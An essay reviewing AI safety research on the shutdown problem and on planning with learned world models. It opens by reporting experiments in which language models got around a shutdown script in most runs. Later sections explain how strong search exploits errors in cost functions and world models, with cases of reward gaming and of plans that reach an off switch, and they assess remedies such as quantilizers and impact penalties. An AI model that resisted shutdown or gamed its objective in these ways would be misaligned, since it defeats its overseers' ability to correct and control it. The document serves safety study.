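Recent shutdown experiments have mostly used language models. In the largest one that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that conflicting instructions caused much of it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is designed to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown evaluation.

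None of the experiments that Thorstad reviews tests an agent that plans with a learned world model. Cullen and colleagues trained their grid-world agents by reinforcement learning, and the language models tested respond to the wording of a request in ways that a planner with a hard-wired cost might not. The predictions about swapping the cost module therefore rest on theory. Engineers could test them with little effort, because DeepMind has published the code for the rocks-and-diamonds world. They could run the same planner with two critics, one trained with past corrections and one without, and count how often each version avoids the user.

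## How strongly present planners optimize

The classical theory assumes a search strong enough to find plans for protecting a goal or cheating at a task. Since 2024, researchers have built several planners close to LeCun's design. The papers, most of them co-authored by LeCun, report how many plans each planner compares and how often it succeeds. These planners lack the full design's guardrails, critic and built-in drives. A person supplies an image of the goal, and the cost of a plan is the distance in latent space between that image and the last state the world model predicts.

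### Sampling planners

Most of these planners search with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). A plan is a list of numbers, such as how far the hand should move along each axis at each step, and CEM improves its guesses about those numbers in rounds:

```
mean = 0 and spread = 1 for every number in the plan
repeat J times:
    draw N plans from a normal distribution with this mean and spread
    run the world model on each plan and compute its cost
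    keep the K plans with the lowest cost
    set mean and spread to those of the K kept plans
carry out the first m actions of the mean, then observe and replan
```

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 2 units along a table in one push. In the first round, it guesses pushes of −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.7 units. The best two are 1.1 and 1.7, so it centers the second round on their mean, 1.4, with a spread of about 0.4. The second round's guesses fall between 0.8 and 2.2, and the best two, 1.9 and 2.2, have a mean of 2.05. After 12 guesses, the robot is within 0.05 units of the right push, although its first guesses were centered on not moving the cup.

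*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) is similar but keeps every plan and weights each in proportion to exp(−cost/λ). If two plans cost 1.0 and 1.1, the better one counts 2.7 times as much when λ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as much when λ is 0.01.

Both methods carry out an average of good plans, which can itself be a bad plan. If half of the best plans move the cup to the left of a lamp and half move it to the right, the average plan moves the cup into the lamp. More rounds usually help, because plans near the lamp score badly and the search shifts to one side.

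### Gradient planners

Gradient planners use the method LeCun suggested for differentiable modules. They start from a single plan, often a random one, and repeatedly move every number in it a little way down the slope of the predicted cost J:

a ← a − η × ∂J/∂a

Here a is the list of actions and η is the step size. If the cost of the cup's push is (a − 2)², η is 0.2 and the robot starts at a = 0, the next values are 0.8, 1.28 and 1.57. Each step takes one run of the world model and one backward pass to compute the slopes. One gradient gives the slope for every number in the plan, whereas CEM has to draw good values for all of them by chance. The gradient planner's speed advantage therefore grows with the length of the plan.

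*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient planner with CEM on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. On one A100 graphics processor, the gradient planner took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to optimize a plan, while CEM took between a few minutes and more than half an hour.

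### Settings and success rates

Meta tested planning on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The world model learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video, none of it from the two labs where the arms were tested. The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the arm at most about 13 centimeters. To choose each action, CEM drew 800 candidates per round for ten rounds, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The arms reached a given point in every trial, but they grasped a cup in only 65% of trials and a box in 25%.

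The planner did better at picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, succeeding 80% of the time with the cup and 65% with the box. This was because people gave it extra images of the intermediate stages, the first showing the gripper holding the object and the second showing the object near its destination. The planner therefore didn't have to work out that it must reach the cup before moving it. Planning with another world model, which generates video, took four minutes per action with a tenth of the samples and never completed the task.

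In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a world model on top of a pretrained image encoder, planned with it in six simulated environments, and found that CEM outperformed gradient descent. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) retested that model and then varied its encoder, predictor, training and planner to find a better combination. Even with the world model fixed, the success rate was very sensitive to the planner's settings.

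| World model, planning with CEM | Tasks | Horizon | Plans × rounds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA 2* | Real arm, with intermediate images: cup, box | 1 action | 800 × 10 | 80%, 65% |
| DINO-WM, retested by Terver and colleagues | Maze, two rooms with a door, Push-T | 30 time steps | 300 × 30 | 82%, 64%, 66% |
| Best model of Terver and colleagues | The same three | 30 time steps | 300 × 30 | 84%, 79%, 70% |
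| Best model of Terver and colleagues | Simulated arm: reach, reach past a wall | 30 time steps | 300 × 15 | 58%, 42% |
| DINO-WM, retested by Agrawal and colleagues | Maze, two rooms with a door, Push-T | 25 time steps | 300 × 30 | 92%, 82%, 92% |

DINO-WM scores 66% on Push-T in one row and 92% in another. Part of the difference probably comes from receding-horizon planning. Agrawal and colleagues had the agent replan after every predicted step, while Terver and colleagues had it carry out its whole plan on Push-T without observing the scene again.

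TD-MPC2, an earlier system, plans to maximize predicted reward, so its training data has to include rewards. According to Terver and colleagues, DINO-WM did better than TD-MPC2 when neither had rewards. They also used TD-MPC2 agents to record 12,600 episodes of simulated arm movements to train their own models.

### Planning at several levels

In 2026 the largest gains came from dividing the search into levels, as LeCun had proposed in 2022. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces HWM, a system with two planners. On the real arm, the upper planner uses CEM to choose two "macro-actions", each a list of four numbers that summarizes a stretch of movement. A slower world model predicts the state after the first macro-action, and the lower planner searches for motor commands to reach that state.

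| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, goal 25 time steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 time steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 time steps | 17% | 61% |
| Large unfamiliar maze | 44% | 83% |
| Real arm: move a cup, from one goal image | 0% | 70% |
| Real arm: move a box, from one goal image | 0% | 60% |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The two-level planner also needed as little as a third of the computing to reach the same success rate. A larger model does not explain the gain, because when the researchers made the one-level model for Push-T roughly twice as large, its success rate at 50 steps fell from 55% to 35%.

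HWM's two levels share one latent space. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own and uses gradient descent at every level. In its hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The upper levels learned to keep the robot's position and drop the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. A three-level planner reached the goal in 73% of trials, compared with 18% for a one-level planner, and used less computation.

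Success stayed between 21% and 31% when the planner searched at one level but measured the cost in a higher level's latent space. Using three levels in a single shared space reached only a little over half of the 73%, so the planner needed both the better measure of distance and the division into shorter problems. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. On Push-T, even a third level lowered success, probably because the recordings were so short that the three-level model could use only 58% of the training data.

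### Dead ends and growing errors

The arm succeeded in 0% of its attempts to move a cup when given one goal image. This is the clearest case of a search caught in a *local minimum*, a plan that no small change improves. The goal image shows the cup in its new place with the gripper beside it. The gripper must first go to the cup, which makes the scene look less like the goal image. A planner that plans only a few steps ahead instead moves the empty gripper toward its position in the goal image and keeps it there.

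To check whether the world model was at fault, the researchers gave the one-level planner a single extra image of the grasp. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both objects. The world model could predict the necessary movements well enough, but without the image CEM had not found them in 15 rounds of 2,400 plans each.

Gradient planners are more prone to getting stuck. Terver and colleagues found that this happened in mazes, where the path to the goal often leads away from it at first. On the simulated arm tasks, where the cost falls steadily as the hand approaches its target, a gradient planner did best.

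The choice of cost also creates dead ends. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that latent distance may not reflect how close a state is to the goal. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall can look almost alike but be a long walk apart. When they changed the geometry of the latent space, planning improved with several search methods.

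A longer horizon makes a planner less short-sighted, but it also makes the search harder. With three choices at each step, there are 729 six-step plans and about 200 trillion 30-step plans. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that a limited number of samples can hurt a planner's performance even when its world model is strong.

Prediction errors also build up, because the world model takes its own last prediction as the input for the next one. Terver and colleagues prove a bound on the error after H steps:

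error ≤ δ × (Λᴴ − 1) / (Λ − 1)

Here δ is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and Λ is the largest factor by which a step can stretch an error that is already there. If Λ is exactly 1, the bound is H × δ. With δ = 0.01, the bound depends mostly on Λ:

| Λ | After 6 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 11.8 |

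These are worst cases, though the proof includes a simple predictor that reaches them. Terver and colleagues expect Λ to be well above 1 in ordinary networks of the kind they used. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a milder result, in which the bound on the loss from planning over T steps is about T times the one-step bound.

Engineers can reduce the problem by training the network so that Λ stays near 1, which Terver and colleagues suggest but did not try. They can also have the planner predict in fewer, longer steps, as the hierarchical planners do. In the HWM experiments, a single long prediction was more accurate than a chain of short ones when looking more than about 1.5 seconds ahead.

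### Plans that fool the world model

Growing errors would matter less if they were random, but a planner favors plans that the world model wrongly predicts will go well, just as it exploits a critic's errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this "hallucinated planning" and treats it as the main way planning with a world model fails.

Agrawal and colleagues ran plans in the simulator and subtracted the cost the world model had predicted for each plan from its real cost. With the gradient planner, this gap grew during the search. The predicted cost kept falling while the real distance to the goal hardly improved. With CEM, there was practically no gap. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradient descent easily reaches latent states unlike any in the training data, and that the predicted cost has many spurious local minima where the search can get stuck.

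They tried two remedies. The first was to run the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and train the world model on what happened. One would hope that experience corrects a working agent in the same way. This training raised success in the maze from 68% to 88% but made no difference on the other two tasks.

The second remedy needs no simulator. During training, it shifts each latent state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the world model to predict the correct next state anyway. This smoothed out many of the false valleys.

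| Task | Gradient planner | Gradient planner after the second remedy | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Two rooms with a door | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Two-jointed arm | 42% | 76% | 66% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. But the improvement over the untreated gradient planner is consistent, and the planner took about a tenth as long as CEM.

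A plan that exploits errors in the world model usually fails, for example by leaving a block in the wrong place. This makes present planners less dangerous as well as less useful. Making predictions reliable under strong search would remove this accidental protection without correcting a badly chosen cost function.

### A measure of search pressure

Success rates depend on the task, so they are a poor measure of how hard a planner searches. Another measure is how far the search moves the agent from picking a plan at random, usually expressed as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the search makes a plan than random choice does, averaged over the plans the agent might end up with. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

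For the simplest search, which draws N random plans and keeps the best, the divergence has a known limit:

ln N − (N − 1)/N

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this bound for language models that write N answers and keep the one with the highest score, and the same mathematics applies to plans. The derivation starts by ranking all plans from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random plan's rank u is uniform, while the rank of the best of N random plans has density N × uᴺ⁻¹. Under that density, the average of ln u is −1/N, so the average of ln(N × uᴺ⁻¹) is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

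The limit is 3.6 nats for N = 100, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 12.8 for N = 1,000,000, so each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats. If one random plan in a million would disable the off switch, a planner that picks the best of 1,000 random plans will choose such a plan at most about once in 1,000 decisions, however low its cost.

The true figure can be far below the limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that also depends on how likely the chosen option was to begin with. If there are only three equally likely plans, picking the best of 1,000 draws moves the distribution by at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats.

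The best-of-N limit does not apply to CEM because only its first round draws from the original distribution. Every later round draws from one that the search has already shifted and narrowed. A Push-T plan in the experiments of Terver and colleagues contains 60 numbers. If CEM moves the mean of each from 0 to 1 and narrows its spread from 1 to 0.01, the distribution shifts by about 4.6 nats per number, or 276 nats for the plan. CEM scores 9,000 plans to do this, whereas keeping the best of 9,000 random plans would shift the distribution by at most 8.1 nats. Reaching 276 nats by random drawing would take around 10¹²⁰ samples.

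Gradient descent has no such limit either. It follows the slope from its starting point instead of choosing among random plans. If many starting points lead to the same final plan, the result is concentrated on a single point, and the divergence has no upper bound.

A planner with a high figure may still not find strange plans. Most of those 276 nats come from precision, such as pushing the block at exactly the right angle. CEM and gradient descent are very good at refining a rough plan they already have, but poor at finding one they can't reach by gradual improvement. If none of CEM's first 300 samples comes near the off switch, later rounds will probably move even further from it.

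Adding hierarchy changes this more than adding samples does. Suppose a robot can reach the switch only by choosing the right one of three moves 20 times in a row. A random sequence of moves would succeed about once in 3.5 billion tries. If an upper level chooses among ten destinations, including the switch, it will consider going to the switch almost every time it plans. The same levels that let a robot arm pick up a cup when given one goal image would also let a planner find the kind of plans the classical theory describes, provided that the world model represents the switch and what it does.

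### Whether the weakness will last

In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* still described such planners' performance as "promising yet still limited". There are reasons to expect some of these limits to remain. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, regardless of hardware. In the HWM experiments, success still falls with distance for every method, including HWM. The gradient planner did not reliably improve with more data about its own failed plans. Terver and colleagues found that larger models did not improve planning in simulated environments.

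The same experiments give stronger grounds for expecting progress. On video of a real arm, Terver and colleagues found that planning improved steadily with larger encoders, deeper predictors and more data. They suggest that the simulated tasks were too easy to need bigger models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports scaling laws that predict how the performance of robot world models improves with training compute, and the researchers checked that these laws held beyond the range used to fit them. Their largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for V-JEPA 2's.

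Hierarchical planning weakens the argument from exponential growth, because two levels that each look a few steps ahead can together cover a distance that one level could not. Reorganizing the search around much the same kind of world model raised success on the cup task from 0% to 70%, so the earlier failure did not come from an inherent limit of learned world models.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned its own models of chess and Go and planned with them at a superhuman level, using a learned policy to guide its search. Those games have a small set of legal moves and a clear result, and MuZero could practice against itself for millions of games. A kitchen robot has none of these advantages, and neither would an agent that runs a company. So present planners seem to be weak mostly because of the quality of their models and the way their search is organized. This weakness will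 probably disappear first in tasks where agents can practice easily and mistakes are easy to score.

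## What strong search does to an imperfect cost, and the proposed remedies

A planner that searches for the lowest cost also favors plans whose cost it underestimates, as Byrnes argued about LeCun's critic. In edge instantiation, most of the chosen plan's apparent advantage comes from something the designers left out or measured badly. Turner repeats the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to maximize its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture.

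### How selection favors errors

Suppose each plan has a true value V, but the planner sees only the score V + X, where X is an error. (The cost is the negative of this score.) If V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 plans averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. V and X have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the chosen plan's true value averages 2.3. With a perfect cost, the planner would have chosen a plan worth 3.2 on average.

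More search still helps in this case, though noise in the cost wastes some of it. The highest-scoring of a million plans has a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4.

Rare, huge errors have a different effect. Suppose the cost function is correct for 999 plans in 1,000 but underestimates the cost of the remaining one so much that the planner always picks it over the others.

| Plans compared | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, rare huge errors |
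|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The planner rarely encounters a huge error in the cost when it searches 100 plans, but it nearly always does when it searches 10,000. The plan it chooses is then no better on average than a random one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They consider errors with heavy tails, where extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, raising the score a plan must reach eventually brings the average true value back to that of a random plan, because an extreme score then most likely comes from one extreme error. If the errors have very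 light tails and the value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

The reassuring half of this result depends on the errors being independent of the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have none. The highest scores then go almost entirely to plans in that range, so the top-scoring plan's true value can't get much above 1. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails, but they think the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

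LeCun's costs can't go below zero, which limits how good a bad plan can look but doesn't ensure that plans with costs near zero are good. If one plan in 10,000 reaches the goal and ten in 10,000 only appear to, a search that finds plans with zero cost will pick one that only appears to reach it ten times out of eleven.

### When distance to the goal misleads

The latent distance that many current planners minimize can mislead them even on an easy task. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies this cost in LeWorldModel, a small world model that LeCun helped to develop. In its TwoRoom task, a dot must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. The researchers computed the cost with the dot at positions all over the map and found that it tracked the length of the path only within about 12 pixels of the goal.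 Some regions far from the goal had a much lower cost than their surroundings, and in every failed attempt the dot got stuck in one of these regions. The success rate fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

They then replaced the world model with the simulator, so that every prediction was correct. For the farthest goals, the success rate was 19%, compared with 24% for the learned model on the same trials. When they also changed the cost to the length of a path through similar training images, the success rate rose to 100%. Comparing four times as many plans under the original cost raised the success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

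Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that on this task the latent distance stops rising about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120, so the dot can lower its cost by moving away. In 26 of 37 failures, it finished farther from the goal than it started. The latent state did contain the dot's position, which a linear formula could recover almost perfectly. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two images and used its estimate as the cost, which raised success from 26% to 98%.

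The learned cost did worse on the original authors' version of the model. Singh had trained it on real images, but the planner used it to score predicted states, where its error was 74% higher. Training it on predicted states as well cut that difference to 11%, but the success rate reached only 34%, compared with 70% for a cost based on the linear formula. LeCun's critic could have the same problem if it learns only from states the agent has observed.

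Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used a different image encoder in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* and also found low costs for positions across a wall from the goal. They measured these costs on real images, so prediction errors did not affect them. Adapting the cost raised success from 54% to 98%.

A dot stuck in the wrong room is harmless, but a similar error in a household robot might not be. Suppose the robot's goal is an image of a tidy living room, and its encoder gives nearly the same latent state to a room with no mess and a room with the mess behind the sofa. Hiding the mess is quicker than sorting it, so the planner chooses to hide it, even if the world model predicts the result perfectly.

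Describing the goal in words doesn't remove the problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model to detect from video whether the arm had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often registered success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the part. The arm was trained by reinforcement learning without planning, as were earlier agents that exploited their rewards. One of them learned to volley a Pong ball forever because a learned reward predictor scored that highly.

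### Errors of the cost and errors of the world model

A plan that exploits an error in the world model usually just fails, but if the prediction is right and the cost is wrong, the agent gets the result it planned, as the robot with the sofa does.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found a way to distinguish errors in the world model's predictions from errors in the cost. They ran 300 plans from the same starting state in a simulator, then used the latent cost to rank both the predicted and the actual outcomes. On Push-T, the correlation between this ranking and the true distance from the goal was 0.19 for predicted outcomes and 0.63 for actual ones, so prediction errors caused much of the misranking. On Cube, where an arm has to move a block, the cost was almost uninformative even for actual outcomes. This held for all five kinds of world model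 they tested.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied a case of world-model error by running CEM with DINO-WM on a task with a wall between two rooms and carrying out the best plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. On average, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was real after ten rounds, but only 44% was real after 20. Agrawal and colleagues had found practically no such gap for CEM, so sampling planners are less robust than those earlier experiments suggested.

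The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the images, the dot moved two units per unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, and the search found plans with actions that were too large. Correcting the labels raised success to 82%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that such errors can't be removed entirely. It defines a world model as exploitable if the model ranks one way of acting above another when the true ranking is the reverse. When an agent can choose from a continuous range of behaviors, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The theorem doesn't imply that the loss will be large, and the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which a weaker form of exploitation can't occur.

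Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know in advance where further optimization starts to do harm, so they should limit it on principle. Tian and colleagues found that point by testing on about 50 practice problems. Stopping the search there gave 56% success on the wall task, as high as at the best possible stopping point. This method works for moving a dot through a maze, but not when a single failure would be catastrophic or when the deployed agent faces problems unlike the practice ones.

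### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that searches less hard on purpose. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. On a sampling planner, it would look like this:

```
draw N plans from the base distribution
run the world model on each plan and compute its cost
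keep the q × N plans with the lowest cost
carry out one of the kept plans, chosen at random
```

Unlike CEM, a quantilizer never moves the distribution it draws from. When N is large, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm expected from acting on the base distribution, even for harms the designers never thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this limit as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01, and explains that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a better expected score.

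In the example with rare huge errors, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks an erroneous plan one time in ten. Its plans have an average true value of about 2.4 however many plans it samples, whereas picking the best of 10,000 gives an average of about zero. But q has to be well above the share of erroneous plans, because with q = 0.001 nearly all the kept plans would be erroneous.

The same limit also caps the chance of success. If only one base plan in 10,000 moves the cup to the coaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 moves it there at most one time in 100.

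MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions, which is a serious problem for receding-horizon planning. Suppose some harm takes ten particular moves in a row, each with a 1% chance in the base distribution, so that the chance of all ten is 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each move separately can raise each chance to 10%, and the chance of the whole sequence to 10⁻¹⁰. If it chose all ten moves at once, it could raise the chance of the sequence only tenfold, to 10⁻¹⁹, but it couldn't use new observations to correct its plan along the way.

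The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to list some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. A language model trained on human text provides a rough version of a suitable distribution, but random motor commands don't, because nobody has shown that they are safe. A planner can easily rank actions, but its designers would need a model of how careful people act, perhaps an amortized actor trained on human demonstrations.

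### Impact penalties

Turner proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. In terms of costs, the planner minimizes

task cost + λ × average of |Vᵢ(plan) − Vᵢ(nothing)|

Here Vᵢ measures how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i, either after carrying out the plan or after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a warehouse robot could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

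| Plan | Task cost | Scores on auxiliary goals | Average change | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a detour | 7 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Drive through cans of paint | 5 | 4, 7, 10 | 3 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Copy the master key | 3 | 16, 16, 13 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 |

With λ = 1, the robot takes the detour. The penalty rules out both breaking things and gaining power, although nobody listed paint or keys. With λ = 0.3, the robot copies the key. If λ is very large, the robot does almost nothing, because most useful work changes what an agent can do next.

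The auxiliary goals need not resemble what people want. In Turner's experiments, randomly generated goals made agents cautious in small grid worlds, and the method also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. But he says his thesis contains no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. The penalty also does not deter damage that leaves the auxiliary scores unchanged.

This remedy suits a planner better than a language model, because a planner can use its world model to simulate doing nothing. The planner would need to estimate Vᵢ for every auxiliary goal and every candidate plan, using either more planning or more critics. If those estimates use latent distance, they inherit its errors. For example, the robot could hide the mess behind the sofa without a penalty if its encoder didn't register the change.

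### Penalties on uncertain predictions

Engineers can train several world models and penalize plans when the models' predictions disagree. Tian and colleagues tried this on the wall task with five predictors and compared it with other changes to the planner. None of these agents replanned.

| Change to the planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
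| Limit actions to the range in the data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Penalize disagreement | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The round-trip check is their own method. A small network looks at two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement between them. If the plan's movement differs from this estimate, its cost goes up. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time, whereas the penalty on disagreement required four extra predictors. But it can lower success where the planner already works, as it did with one world model on Push-T, from 67% to 52%.

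The check helps less when the agent replans. On the wall task, with a search that stopped after ten rounds, it raised success from 88% to 89%. On Cube, it still raised success from 70% to 81%.

Predictors trained on the same faulty data can agree on the same mistake. Their agreement also can't be used to detect errors in the cost, since every predictor may correctly predict the mess behind the sofa. You and your colleagues tested a related remedy that penalizes predicted states far from the training data. For the farthest TwoRoom goals, this penalty raised the success rate from 27% to 41%, while correcting the distance measure raised it to 95%.

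These penalties are easier to apply to planners than to language models, because each candidate plan comes with predicted states that engineers can compare and check. But the penalties also make the agent avoid unfamiliar actions, including good ones. In a new building, where most predictions are uncertain, a strong penalty could keep a hospital cart from moving at all.

### Staying close to demonstrated behavior

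Another approach is to keep the agent near actions that people have demonstrated. Pham and Bera (2026) report in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that a Push-T search reached a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the expert's 4.75, with actions up to 2.32 times as large. Their method starts the search from actions like those in demonstrations, limits the range of the final plan, and adds a second measure of the goal based on the positions of objects. Together, these changes raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from staying near the demonstrations.

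Limiting each action may not prevent a bad combination of ordinary ones. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range in the data, and enforcing the limit didn't reduce the share of solved problems that CEM later lost.

Developers of language models usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and engineers could similarly penalize a planner's divergence from demonstrated plans. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so one plan in a billion has an error above 1,000. An agent that chooses such plans 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two random plans. If the agent instead chooses plans with errors above a million once in 100,000 decisions, its average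 score rises by about as much, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The true value need not improve in either case.

The penalty fails here because it limits an average over all plans, so one very rare plan can become ten million times as likely while barely increasing the penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward instead, but warn that this can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

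## Whether a built-in objective settles the debate over coherence theorems

The classical theory needed a reason to expect that advanced AI systems would maximize utility, whatever their design. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that the popularity of expected utility maximization among academics wouldn't give an AI a reason to adopt it. The usual argument was that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will needlessly give up things it values, and that a capable agent won't do that. Researchers cited coherence theorems as proof of the first claim.

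The designers of an objective-driven agent build in an objective, so they don't need a coherence theorem to show that one round of planning serves it. It is less clear that the agent's behavior over a whole day serves a single objective.

### The theorem and the money pump

The best-known of these theorems comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, and it uses four axioms:

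1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
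4. *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, and keep Y when the chance of Z is large enough.

An agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

The theorem doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates an axiom, and money-pump arguments are meant to fill that gap. Suppose a robot prefers the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the garage, and the garage to the kitchen, and will spend one unit of battery to move somewhere it prefers. Starting in the garage, it goes to the hall, then to the kitchen, then back to the garage, using three units of battery. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must pay for something it could have kept for free,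 even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

### Objections and replies

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the robot would take at that point in its history and 0 to any other action. So if all we know about a future AI is that it maximizes some utility function, we can't predict what it will do. To predict that it will gather resources or resist shutdown, we also have to know that its utility depends on outcomes, such as the number of chess games it wins.

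*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that coherence pushes agents toward pursuing goals. This pressure wouldn't prove that agents will become goal-directed, but it could be enough to support a forecast that they will. Shah himself thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but he argued that this is a claim about people, which the theorem can't establish.

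Thornley raised a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems that researchers had cited and found none showing that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't deal with losses. "Dutch book" arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem also covers such strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

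Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which Completeness rules out.

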